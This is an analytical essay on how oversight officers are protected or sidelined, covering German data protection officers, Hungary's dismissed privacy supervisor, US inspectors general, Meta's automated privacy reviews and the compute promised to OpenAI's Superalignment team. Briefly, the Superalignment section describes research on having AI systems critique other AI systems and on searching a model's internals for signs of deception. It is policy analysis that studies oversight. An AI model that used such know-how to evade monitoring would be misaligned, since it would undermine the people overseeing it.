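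An officer's protection can also depend on the number of staff. GÖRG's *No special protection against dismissal for data protection officers* (2020) describes an officer whose employer had between ten and thirteen people regularly processing personal data when it appointed him in 2010. Seven years later it dismissed him with ordinary notice. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 223/19* (2019) that special protection ends when the number of employees falls below the legal threshold, and the year of continuing protection then begins. A small company that shrinks, for whatever reason, can therefore end its officer's tenure without removing him from the post. Parliament can end the tenure of many officers at once by raising the threshold. In November 2019 it raised the general threshold from ten people to twenty, though companies whose data processing is especially risky need an officer whatever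 their size.

Not every German compliance post has such protection. Companies that produce certain waste must appoint a waste officer, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Abberufung als Betriebsbeauftragter für Abfall* (2023) treats that appointment as one the employer can withdraw unilaterally.

A government, unlike a company, can abolish a post by changing the law that created it. Hungary did this to András Jóri, whom parliament had elected data protection supervisor in September 2008 for six years. He could lose the post early only on a few listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a long failure to perform his duties, and only if two-thirds of parliament agreed. According to *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, Jóri had conducted high-profile investigations. A new constitution ended his term almost three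 years early when it took effect on January 1, 2012. A new authority took over his work, and the president, on the prime minister's proposal, appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years.

The European Commission sued Hungary in the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the government argued that EU law required the authority to be independent in its work, that it had been so both before and after the change, and that EU law gave no particular person a right to run it. The government also argued that a country free to choose its type of authority could later choose another, and that a new institution needed a new head. It added that Jóri had opposed the new model and had said he would not accept the post.

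This argument has some merit, because a country that could never end a supervisor's term early might have to wait years to merge two weak authorities or replace one official with a board. But the court focused on how the possibility of early removal affects a supervisor still in office. If a government could end a term early whenever it reorganized, a supervisor would have reason to please it throughout the term. The judges called this "prior compliance". The threat could have this effect even if the government never carried it out, so the court did not need to decide whether Hungary had wanted to punish Jóri.

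The judges accepted that Hungary could change its institutional model, but held that it had to let the supervisor finish his term, if necessary through transitional arrangements. They found that the new authority, though structured differently, had essentially the same tasks and took over Jóri's open files. Hungary had therefore removed him without following its own rules for removal.

The ruling did much less for Jóri himself, whose original term by then had less than six months left. It declared that Hungary had broken EU law but left Hungary to decide how to comply. The government had warned that the only remedy was to dismiss Péterfalvi, which would repeat the offence. The court replied that this was a question about compliance and refused to declare Péterfalvi's position unaffected. Privacy Laws & Business concluded that the decision implied Jóri's reinstatement, but the judges had not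 ordered it. Hungary paid Jóri compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

Later European cases followed similar reasoning. In 2016 the EU court held that Spain could not end the terms of two members of its telecommunications regulator early merely because it had merged the regulator into a larger body. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, whose post had ceased to exist on the same day as Jóri's. It went further than the EU court by finding that Baka had lost the post because he had publicly criticized the government's judicial reforms.

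American law allows abolition more readily. Courts generally let a public employer abolish a protected employee's job without the usual dismissal hearing if the reorganization is genuine and not a pretext. In 1802 Congress abolished sixteen judgeships whose holders had life tenure, and the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether this amounted to removing the judges.

A reasonable test is whether someone else now does the same work. It explains the results for LH and Jóri, and outsiders can compare tasks more easily than motives. It fits the German merger case less well, because the merged organization presumably still had personal data to protect. It would also miss a reorganization that really ends the work, which may be the worst outcome for oversight.

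### What US law promises inspectors general

More than 70 inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from the inside. The head of a large department cannot dismiss its inspector general. Only the president can, and he or she needs no particular reason but must notify Congress. Congress has amended the system several times, usually after a dispute exposed a gap.

| Law | What it added | What it left open |
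|---|---|---|
| Inspector General Act of 1978 | Access to an agency's records; an explanation to Congress for each removal | The president could remove first and explain later |
| 2008 reform | 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal; publication of the inspector's own budget request | The president could put an inspector on leave for the 30 days |
| 2016 act | Access despite secrecy rules in other laws | No power to force an agency to hand over records |
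| 2022 act | Limits on leave and on who can stand in; detailed reasons for a removal | No stated remedy for an unlawful removal; no control over the release of funds |

### The Justice Department's records

The 1978 act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies. For years the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, gave the department's inspector general grand jury evidence, wiretap material and credit reports on request. In 2010 its lawyers decided that this might be illegal, because separate laws restrict who may see such material and none of them mentions inspectors general. FBI staff began screening requested files for anything they thought they could not share, and the inspector general then needed permission from the attorney general or the deputy attorney general for each review.

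Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, told Congress that this made him ask the officials he was supposed to oversee for permission to see their files. He eventually received the material for his main reviews, though sometimes after months of delay. One review concerned the FBI's detention of material witnesses, people held because they might have evidence about someone else's crime. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress about such obstacles at the Justice Department and two smaller agencies.

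Congress first responded in December 2014 with a budget provision that barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. The FBI continued its file reviews, and Horowitz reported this to Congress. In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that the department could share the restricted material for many but not all of the inspector general's reviews. In its view, the general words of the 1978 act did not override the specific secrecy laws.

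Horowitz's job was never in question. The FBI had no power to dismiss him, but it controlled the files and faced few consequences for withholding them. The substitution argument predicts this, although the FBI also had an ordinary reason to withhold them, since unlawful disclosure of grand jury evidence can be contempt of court. The Justice Department's own legal experts partly agreed with the FBI. But the inspector general's office had operated for about two decades before anyone at the department considered the problem serious enough to change the practice.

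The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 reversed the legal presumption. Inspectors general now have access to their agencies' records regardless of other laws, unless an act of Congress expressly mentions them and limits their access. The attorney general can still refuse requests for grand jury evidence from inspectors general at other departments, but not from the Justice Department's own.

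Inspectors general can subpoena private companies but still cannot subpoena federal agencies, so one who meets a refusal can do little except complain to the agency's head and to Congress. The attorney general can also still stop the Justice Department's inspector general from pursuing certain sensitive matters, including some involving undercover operations or national security. The attorney general must explain the decision in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress, so this blocks an investigation more visibly than delays over files do.

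### Leave, replacement and dismissal

The 2008 reform required 30 days' notice so that Congress would have time to object before an inspector general left. In April 2020 President Trump gave notice that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump immediately put him on leave. In May he did the same to Steve Linick at the State Department. Both men formally remained in office during the notice period but could not do their work. Linick's temporary replacement kept another State Department job at the same time.

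Trump removed Glenn Fine from an oversight role that spring without dismissing him. Fine was the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, and other inspectors general had just chosen him to lead a committee overseeing about $2 trillion in pandemic relief. Only a serving inspector general, permanent or acting, could lead it. In April, a week after Fine's selection, Trump named someone else acting inspector general at the Defense Department, so Fine went back to being deputy and lost the committee role. He resigned in May. The law on removals did not protect him because he had never held the permanent post. The timing makes this one of the clearest examples of reassignment as an alternative to dismissal, although presidents also replace acting officials for ordinary reasons.

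The 2022 act dealt with most of these moves. A president can now put an inspector general on leave during the notice period only after finding that the person's presence poses a specific kind of threat, such as the destruction of evidence, and explaining this to Congress. A temporary replacement must normally come from the staff of an inspector general's office. This rule would have excluded Linick's replacement but not Fine's, because Fine's replacement was already an inspector general at another agency. The act also requires the president to give detailed reasons for each removal, but those reasons do not have to justify it.

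On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in emails that cited "changing priorities". He had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or detailed reasons. The limits on leave were irrelevant because they applied to the notice period, which he had skipped.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge, ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could give Congress proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Like Jóri, the inspectors won a ruling that their removal was unlawful but did not get their offices back. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission makes stronger protection harder to write into law, although it did not concern a duty to notify Congress.

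### The council's money

The inspectors general also depend on the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. It trains their staff, investigates complaints against inspectors general and runs websites where many of them publish reports and receive tips. The inspectors' offices contribute much of its money, but the White House budget office has to release it.

In late September 2025 the budget office told the council that it would get no money for the financial year starting on October 1. A spokesman for the office justified the decision by saying that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. Several inspectors' websites went offline. In November, after objections from the Republican senators Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, the office temporarily released part of the money.

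No inspector general lost a job over the council's funds, and their offices, which have separate budgets, could continue to investigate. But for a time they lost a place to publish and a channel through which employees and the public could report wrongdoing. The 2008 reform lets Congress compare the amount an inspector general requested with the amount the president proposed, but it does not help when the budget office withholds money Congress has already approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts such withholding, but inspectors general cannot easily enforce it themselves and depend on Congress or its audit office to act.

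## Meta: protected compliance officers and the automation of risk review

Meta is one of the few technology companies whose compliance officers have protection from dismissal that was imposed from outside. That protection comes from a legal settlement, whereas statutes protect Germany's data protection officers and the US inspectors general. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company, then called Facebook, not to mislead users about their privacy. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept 20 years of new requirements to settle charges that it had violated the order, partly by letting outside apps collect data about users' friends. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

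### What the settlement requires

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which put the settlement into effect, requires the company to designate one or more compliance officers responsible for its privacy program. A board committee of independent directors must approve them, and the company can remove them from the post only if a majority of that committee agrees. The committee may agree to a removal for any reason.

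The committee's members are also protected, because removing a director solely for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held more than half of the votes at the time of the settlement but less than two-thirds, so he could not do it alone. The same threshold applies if someone removes a director for another reason to get around the rule, but the drafters included no similar clause against taking away a compliance officer's staff or duties.

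The order also requires the company to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to document the decision. If a product poses a material risk, for example because it is aimed at minors or uses health data, the company must also write a report. The report must list safeguards that the company considered but did not adopt, with the reasons.

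Every quarter the compliance officers report on these reviews to the chief executive and an outside assessor. They and the chief executive also certify to the FTC each quarter that the program complies with the order, and a false certification exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. The assessor, whom both the committee and the FTC must approve, evaluates the program every two years and must not rely mainly on management's assertions. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present. The order does not give the compliance officers a similar private session, specify their reporting line, or require a minimum staff or budget.

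### Was Protti a protected officer?

Michel Protti, who has led Meta's privacy program since the settlement, almost certainly holds one of the protected posts. On the day of the FTC's announcement, Business Insider reported that Facebook was nominating him, a former product marketing executive, as chief privacy officer for its products, subject to confirmation by the new committee. The order requires one of the designated compliance officers to be "the Chief Privacy Officer for Product". Protti used that title in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* in April 2020 and described his task as helping Facebook implement the order. His title is now Chief Compliance and Privacy Officer, Product.

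The committee can reject a nominee, but the company chooses whom to propose. Management therefore had a large say in who received the protection.

### From human approval to instant decisions

Until 2025, Meta's risk assessors had to approve changes to its apps before they could go out to billions of users, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a May 2025 report based on internal documents. The assessors reviewed privacy and other risks, such as harm to minors and the spread of false information.

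The documents described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify itself that it had met those requirements before launch. People would no longer review projects by default. Product teams would decide when to ask for a human review, for example when a project posed new kinds of risk or they wanted more feedback.

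Protti had told staff in March that Meta was "empowering product teams" and aimed to simplify decisions. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that privacy teams might lose authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER. The automated system became the normal approval route rather than a parallel path for exceptional cases.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited the automated ones, and that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be accurate, since even a sensitive area has routine decisions. But the arrangement depends on someone correctly identifying the novel or complex projects, and much of that job had passed to the people who wanted to launch them.

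Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", although he agreed that reviews could be streamlined. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected that faster launches with less opposition would create higher risks. But Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought AI could reduce duplicated effort and was necessary for moving quickly, provided that people checked it.

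The European Union was a partial exception. An internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. Meta therefore expected to keep a different arrangement where the law required it to exercise more oversight.

### The layoffs of October 2025

In October 2025 Protti told staff in a memo that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization. The company did not disclose how many, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100, based on press reports. Protti wrote that replacing custom manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and that some areas therefore needed fewer roles. Meta also attributed the restructuring to the maturity of its program, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees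 their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

The cuts affected managers of product risk programs, a shared services team and a group called Global Security & Privacy. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* explains that Meta folded that group into a new unit, Regulatory Compliance Programs. Radical Compliance, citing press reports, wrote that the new unit would apparently also absorb the data protection officer's office. It also wrote that the affected teams seemed to be the ones responsible for complying with the 2019 settlement.

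Radical Compliance, which covers corporate compliance, found Meta's explanation plausible. The company had hired heavily in the early 2020s, laid people off in 2023 and then hired again, and a better-organized compliance program may need fewer people. But Radical Compliance warned that chief executives may use AI as cover for cuts they already wanted. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta laid off 600 people from its AI division in the same week. Those larger cuts, in a unit with no oversight role, count against the idea that Meta was singling out its reviewers.

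### Risk review in 2026

Meta extended the new system in 2026. In March, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) announced that the company was turning its privacy review into a broader risk review "with AI at its core". The system fills in documents, identifies legal requirements and checks proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti wrote that the goal was for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI now makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

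That suggests more human checking than the plan NPR described, in which most projects would receive an instant decision. Protti did not specify whether experts check each case before launch or audit a sample afterwards. The difference matters because a reviewer cannot prevent a launch by auditing it afterwards.

The review workload has grown from an average of 1,200 products and features a month, according to Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), to 1,800 products, features and data practices a month by August 2026, according to its *Privacy progress update*. The two totals may not count the same things, but they help explain Meta's argument about scale. If people handled a tenth of the 1,800, they would review about 180 a month. Meta also says that it has turned its legal obligations into hundreds of reusable requirements, such as a deadline for deleting a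 user's data, and that senior experts decide cases the requirements do not cover. On Krieger's point about incentives, Meta now describes privacy as a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams.

It is still unclear whether the automated reviews are better, because Protti's post claims greater accuracy without giving error rates. Meta has published a comparison for a related activity, removing harmful posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that new AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people in Meta's tests, but that employees complained the systems misunderstood nuance. Neither the figure nor the complaints can be applied to risk review, because judging an existing post is a different task from predicting how people might misuse a new feature.

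### Does an automated review satisfy the order?

The order protects some people and requires some procedures, but there are gaps between the two.

| Provision | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote to remove a compliance officer | The officer's post | The officer's staff, budget, duties and reporting line |
| Two-thirds vote to remove a committee member | Directors who do privacy work in good faith | How hard they question management |
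| Review before each new or changed product | The existence of a review | Who or what conducts it |
| Written report on material risks | A record of risks and unused safeguards | Who writes it and who can object |
| Quarterly certification | Personal responsibility at the top | How far the signers rely on subordinates |
| Outside assessor | An independent test of the program | Whether the public sees the results |

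The order's wording probably allows automated reviews. The order requires a review that assesses the risks, the safeguards and the notice given to users, but does not require a person to carry it out. Its clause on monitoring outside apps specifically mentions "manual reviews", so the drafters could have required them for Meta's own products. They also told Meta to adjust its program in light of more efficient technology.

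But an automated decision has to be an actual assessment. Suppose a team wants to suggest new friends using location data that an app already collects for maps. The team states on the questionnaire that it will collect no new data, and the system approves the project. The answer is true, but nobody has considered whether the app might suggest a patient as a friend to someone from the same clinic. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, a critique by a privacy advocacy group, argues that a risk assessment requires understanding who will use a product and whom it will affect. A review that regularly missed such problems would be hard to reconcile with the order, whether software or an overworked employee conducted it.

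Automation could also catch problems that people miss. The FTC complained that coding errors in Meta's Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let children join group chats with contacts their parents had not approved. A system that scans code might have found those errors, which a reviewer reading a product proposal would probably have missed.

The rule that nothing could launch without a risk assessor's approval was apparently Meta's own, so management could drop it without asking the FTC to change the order. The order does not state that a rejection prevents a launch. It requires a record of each reviewed product that the company went on to launch, and the possible review decisions in that record include rejection. However, an officer who knew that Meta had ignored a rejection would have trouble certifying that the program was working.

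### No finding of a breach

No authority is known to have found that the automation or the layoffs violated the order. The FTC accused Meta in 2023 of failing to run an effective privacy program, as the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, recounted. That was before the automation, when people conducted nearly all the reviews. Meta replied that it had complied. The FTC proposed new restrictions, including a ban on making money from minors' data, but has not made them final.

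Much of the dispute since then has been over who may change the order. Meta argued that only the federal court that approved the settlement could do so, while the FTC decided in January 2025 that it had the authority. The trial judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agreement, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The two sides were still arguing before the judge over who had authority in November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

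In a separate case, a New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy and other subjects, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The next month, a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion. The case concerned Meta's public statements and did not decide whether its reviews complied with the FTC's order.

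The outside assessor is better placed than the public to judge the new system. When Meta changes a safeguard during an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. If Meta kept to the order's original deadlines, the current two-year period began around April 2025, as the automation was spreading, and will end around April 2027. The assessor's report then goes to the FTC, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

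### When the protected officer agrees

Protti announced both the automation and the job cuts, and nothing on the public record suggests that he opposed either. Dismissal protection allows an officer to refuse a request from the chief executive, but he may not want to. Protti may have concluded, with more information than his critics, that the old process wasted experts' time on routine cases, which is the kind of judgment an independent officer is supposed to make. A company can also propose an officer who tends to agree with it, and dismissal protection then makes that officer difficult to replace. The order does not expressly let the committee remove an officer on its own initiative for being too accommodating.

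Protti has a personal reason for caution because he must certify the program every quarter. But he may base his certifications on his own knowledge, quarterly reports, incident reports and certifications from subordinates. If the automated system misses a risk and nobody notices, he can still sign in good faith.

The reviewers below him had no such protection. A reviewer who thought the new process was dangerous could speak to the FTC, because the order requires Meta to let the agency interview any employee who agrees. But Meta did not need the committee's consent to dismiss reviewers or to stop sending them projects, just as Credit Suisse did not need its board's consent to remove managing directors below its chief risk officer. The case is therefore poor evidence for the substitution argument, because Meta's executives had no apparent wish to remove the one reviewer known to be protected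 and could dismiss the others directly.

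## OpenAI's Superalignment team: the promise of a fifth of the computing power

Meta's settlement protected the posts of its compliance officers but set no minimum budget for their work. By contrast, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a specific share of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems, but it is not known to have protected the researchers from dismissal or reorganization. Ten months later it dissolved the team that led the research, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share.

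Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member. Leike was the company's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Their team did research and had no power to block OpenAI's products, so they were not overseers like the risk officers at Lehman or MF Global.

### Why the team needed compute

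Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell which answer is better. A future system might write a program so complicated that nobody would notice a flaw it had hidden. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the team, set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling such systems within four years. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to work on the harder problem of controlling more capable systems.

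Leike explained the plan in episode 24 of a podcast about AI risk (Filan, 2023). He said the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment". It had about 20 people, and he doubted that it would exceed 100 within the four years. He expected most of its growth to come from copies of the AI researcher, so a shortage of chips would eventually be like a shortage of staff.

The earlier stages of the work also needed chips. The team wanted to use AI systems to find errors in the work of other AI systems. With more compute, such a system can produce many criticisms of the same work and keep the best one. The team also hoped to search automatically through a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Researchers can develop a method like that on a small model with little compute, but they have to run it on one of the largest models to find out whether it works there.

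### What OpenAI promised

The announcement described the promise in two ways. At the top, OpenAI said it was starting the new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating 20 percent of that compute "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

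Leike explained that summer that "secured to date" included chips OpenAI had ordered as well as those it could already use. The company had not committed a fixed share of anything it acquired later, though he was optimistic that the team could get more if it had a good use for it. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, Superalignment might invent a method, and another team might then use most of the compute to apply it on a large scale.

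He told Filan that OpenAI had chosen 20 percent because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train leading models.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…*). The team drew on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20 percent. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew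 and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The figure came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, according to *OpenAI #16*, a post on the blog thezvi that quotes the article at length. One researcher said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. The article also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

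Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They were also close to a team that wanted more chips, as most research teams probably do. But both investigations, published almost two years apart, found that the team got only a small fraction of the computing power it expected, and Leike said publicly that it had struggled for compute. OpenAI has allocation records that could show how much the team received.

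In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise, and if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research. The company replied that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would devote "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work across the company, as NDTV reported.

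Leike's 2023 remark to Wiblin that other teams might use the compute partly supports this. But he was talking about work on superintelligence alignment, whereas Altman's wording covers any safety effort, including work on current products. Altman's post also left out "secured to date", so a reader could take it as a promise of a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever have.

### How much compute is 20 percent?

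One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that its fleet grew tenfold by the fourth year.

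| Units of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of the whole fleet, every year | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 360 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives 18 times as much compute as the least generous. Because the fleet grows, a promise based on its 2023 size covers a smaller share of it each year. Twenty units are a fifth of the fleet in the first year but 2 percent in the fourth, when five units are 0.5 percent.

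If the team received 1 to 2 percent of the fleet in the first year, it got one or two units. That is too little under every reading of the promise except the one that leaves most of the compute until the last year. Under that reading, nobody could show until the four years end in July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. If other teams' work also counts, nobody can tell from Superalignment's share alone whether OpenAI kept it.

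It made sense to give the team most of its compute late. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and the AI researcher that would need the most chips did not exist yet. Giving 20 people a fifth of the company's chips immediately might have wasted many of the chips. But this does not explain why executives routinely refused requests for extra compute from a team that, according to Kahn's sources, had ambitious ideas it could not pursue. It also does not fit Murati's reported reply, since she could have told Leike if the plan was to provide the compute later.

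Hardware quality adds another ambiguity. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. The company's total compute equals that of 200 old chips, so a team that gets 20 old chips has 20 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute. The team may also be unable to run experiments on the company's newest models if those need newer hardware.

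### What a checkable promise would specify

A promise that outsiders could check would need a baseline and a schedule. The baseline could be the total computing capacity of the company's chips on a given date, including chips on order. For the invented company with 100 units, the schedule might be at least five units a year, with a minimum for each quarter. A quarterly minimum would have shown within months whether Superalignment was getting its compute. To avoid wasting chips, the company could let the team carry unused compute forward, as long as executives could not use the carryover as a reason to refuse the team compute later.

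The promise would also have to account for hardware quality, by measuring computation instead of counting chips and perhaps by reserving time on the newest cluster. It would also have to define which work counts as safety work. Leike pointed out to Filan that training chatbots on human preferences, originally an alignment method, had also made them much more valuable commercially. A company that counts all such training as safety work could reach 20 percent without giving any computing power to research on future systems.

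Finally, someone outside the company would need access to the allocation records. Companies have good reason not to publish how much computing power they have, since the figure would help competitors, but an outside auditor could confirm the percentage without revealing the total. OpenAI's promise was more specific than the EU law that entitles data protection officers to resources, which gives no number, but the promise included no schedule or outside auditor.

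### The end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI and no longer helped direct the team. Five of them said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, while another said the shortage had existed from the start.

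The timing could suggest that Altman or his allies were punishing the team, but Sutskever's absence may be enough to explain any worsening of the shortage. According to the same sources, he was the only member with enough influence in the company to win arguments about compute. If the shortage began earlier, neither explanation fully accounts for it. Executives also had a simpler motive to defund the team, even if they had no objection to its research, because they could use every chip they withheld for a product or a new model.

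OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On compute, he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that its research was getting harder to do.

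The company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. With both leaders gone, it had an ordinary reason to reorganize, though it could have appointed replacements. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing and close feedback between safety work and model development, an approach OpenAI took further in later reorganizations.

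By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on long-term risk had left within several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle the technology responsibly, so he was not a neutral observer.

The promise also helped OpenAI keep researchers before it had to deliver any compute. Thezvi notes that Leike told the New Yorker the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of the promise could resign when the compute did not arrive, but they had already spent that time at OpenAI.

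### Losing research is different from losing a reviewer

The Superalignment team was studying problems that mostly did not exist yet, while other groups at OpenAI handled the safety of current models. Dissolving it therefore did not clear the way for an immediate product release, as sidelining a reviewer with the power to block one can. Leike had said in 2023 that his team was not ideally placed to audit the company's systems because it was not independent of OpenAI.

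Other organizations can also make up for lost research more easily than for a lost veto over releases. Superalignment published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and researchers anywhere can build on it. Google DeepMind and the AI developer Anthropic were working on related problems, but neither could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model.

But reviewers depend on research too. Leike told Filan he worried about a situation in which a company has a powerful new system that is probably safe, but some experts still have doubts and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, then another, and their tests remain inconclusive. He thought the way to avoid this was to become very good at measuring whether a system is aligned. Without such measurements, even a reviewer who can block a release may struggle to justify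 doing so. Lehman's risk managers were in a similar position, without loss estimates for the firm's property investments.

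## OpenAI's release reviews and the reorganizations of 2024 to 2026

The Superalignment researchers could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but other groups at the company took part in release decisions. Between 2021 and 2026 OpenAI created two bodies to review its models, moved three successive heads of its risk-testing team to other work, closed two smaller groups and put its safety staff under a research executive. These changes affected who could delay a release and whom they answered to. They are not evidence that executives were getting around a rule, because none of these people is known to have had protection from dismissal, and OpenAI could dismiss safety staff, as it did with three researchers in October 2026.

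### A safety board shared with Microsoft

In 2021 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed review before its first release or use in further products. By then the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4.

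A joint board had an advantage over an internal reviewer, because OpenAI's executives could not reassign Microsoft's staff or cut their budget. But Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so it also stood to gain from early releases.

The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, the chief executive, described two cases from around the end of 2022 in which the safety board's approval was missing. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved several features planned for GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had not approved the most controversial features. The directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without completing the required review.

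A 2025 Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, gave a similar account. As quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, it reported that Altman had withheld information from the directors on several subjects, including a violation of the safety board's procedures. The two magazines may have relied on some of the same former directors as sources.

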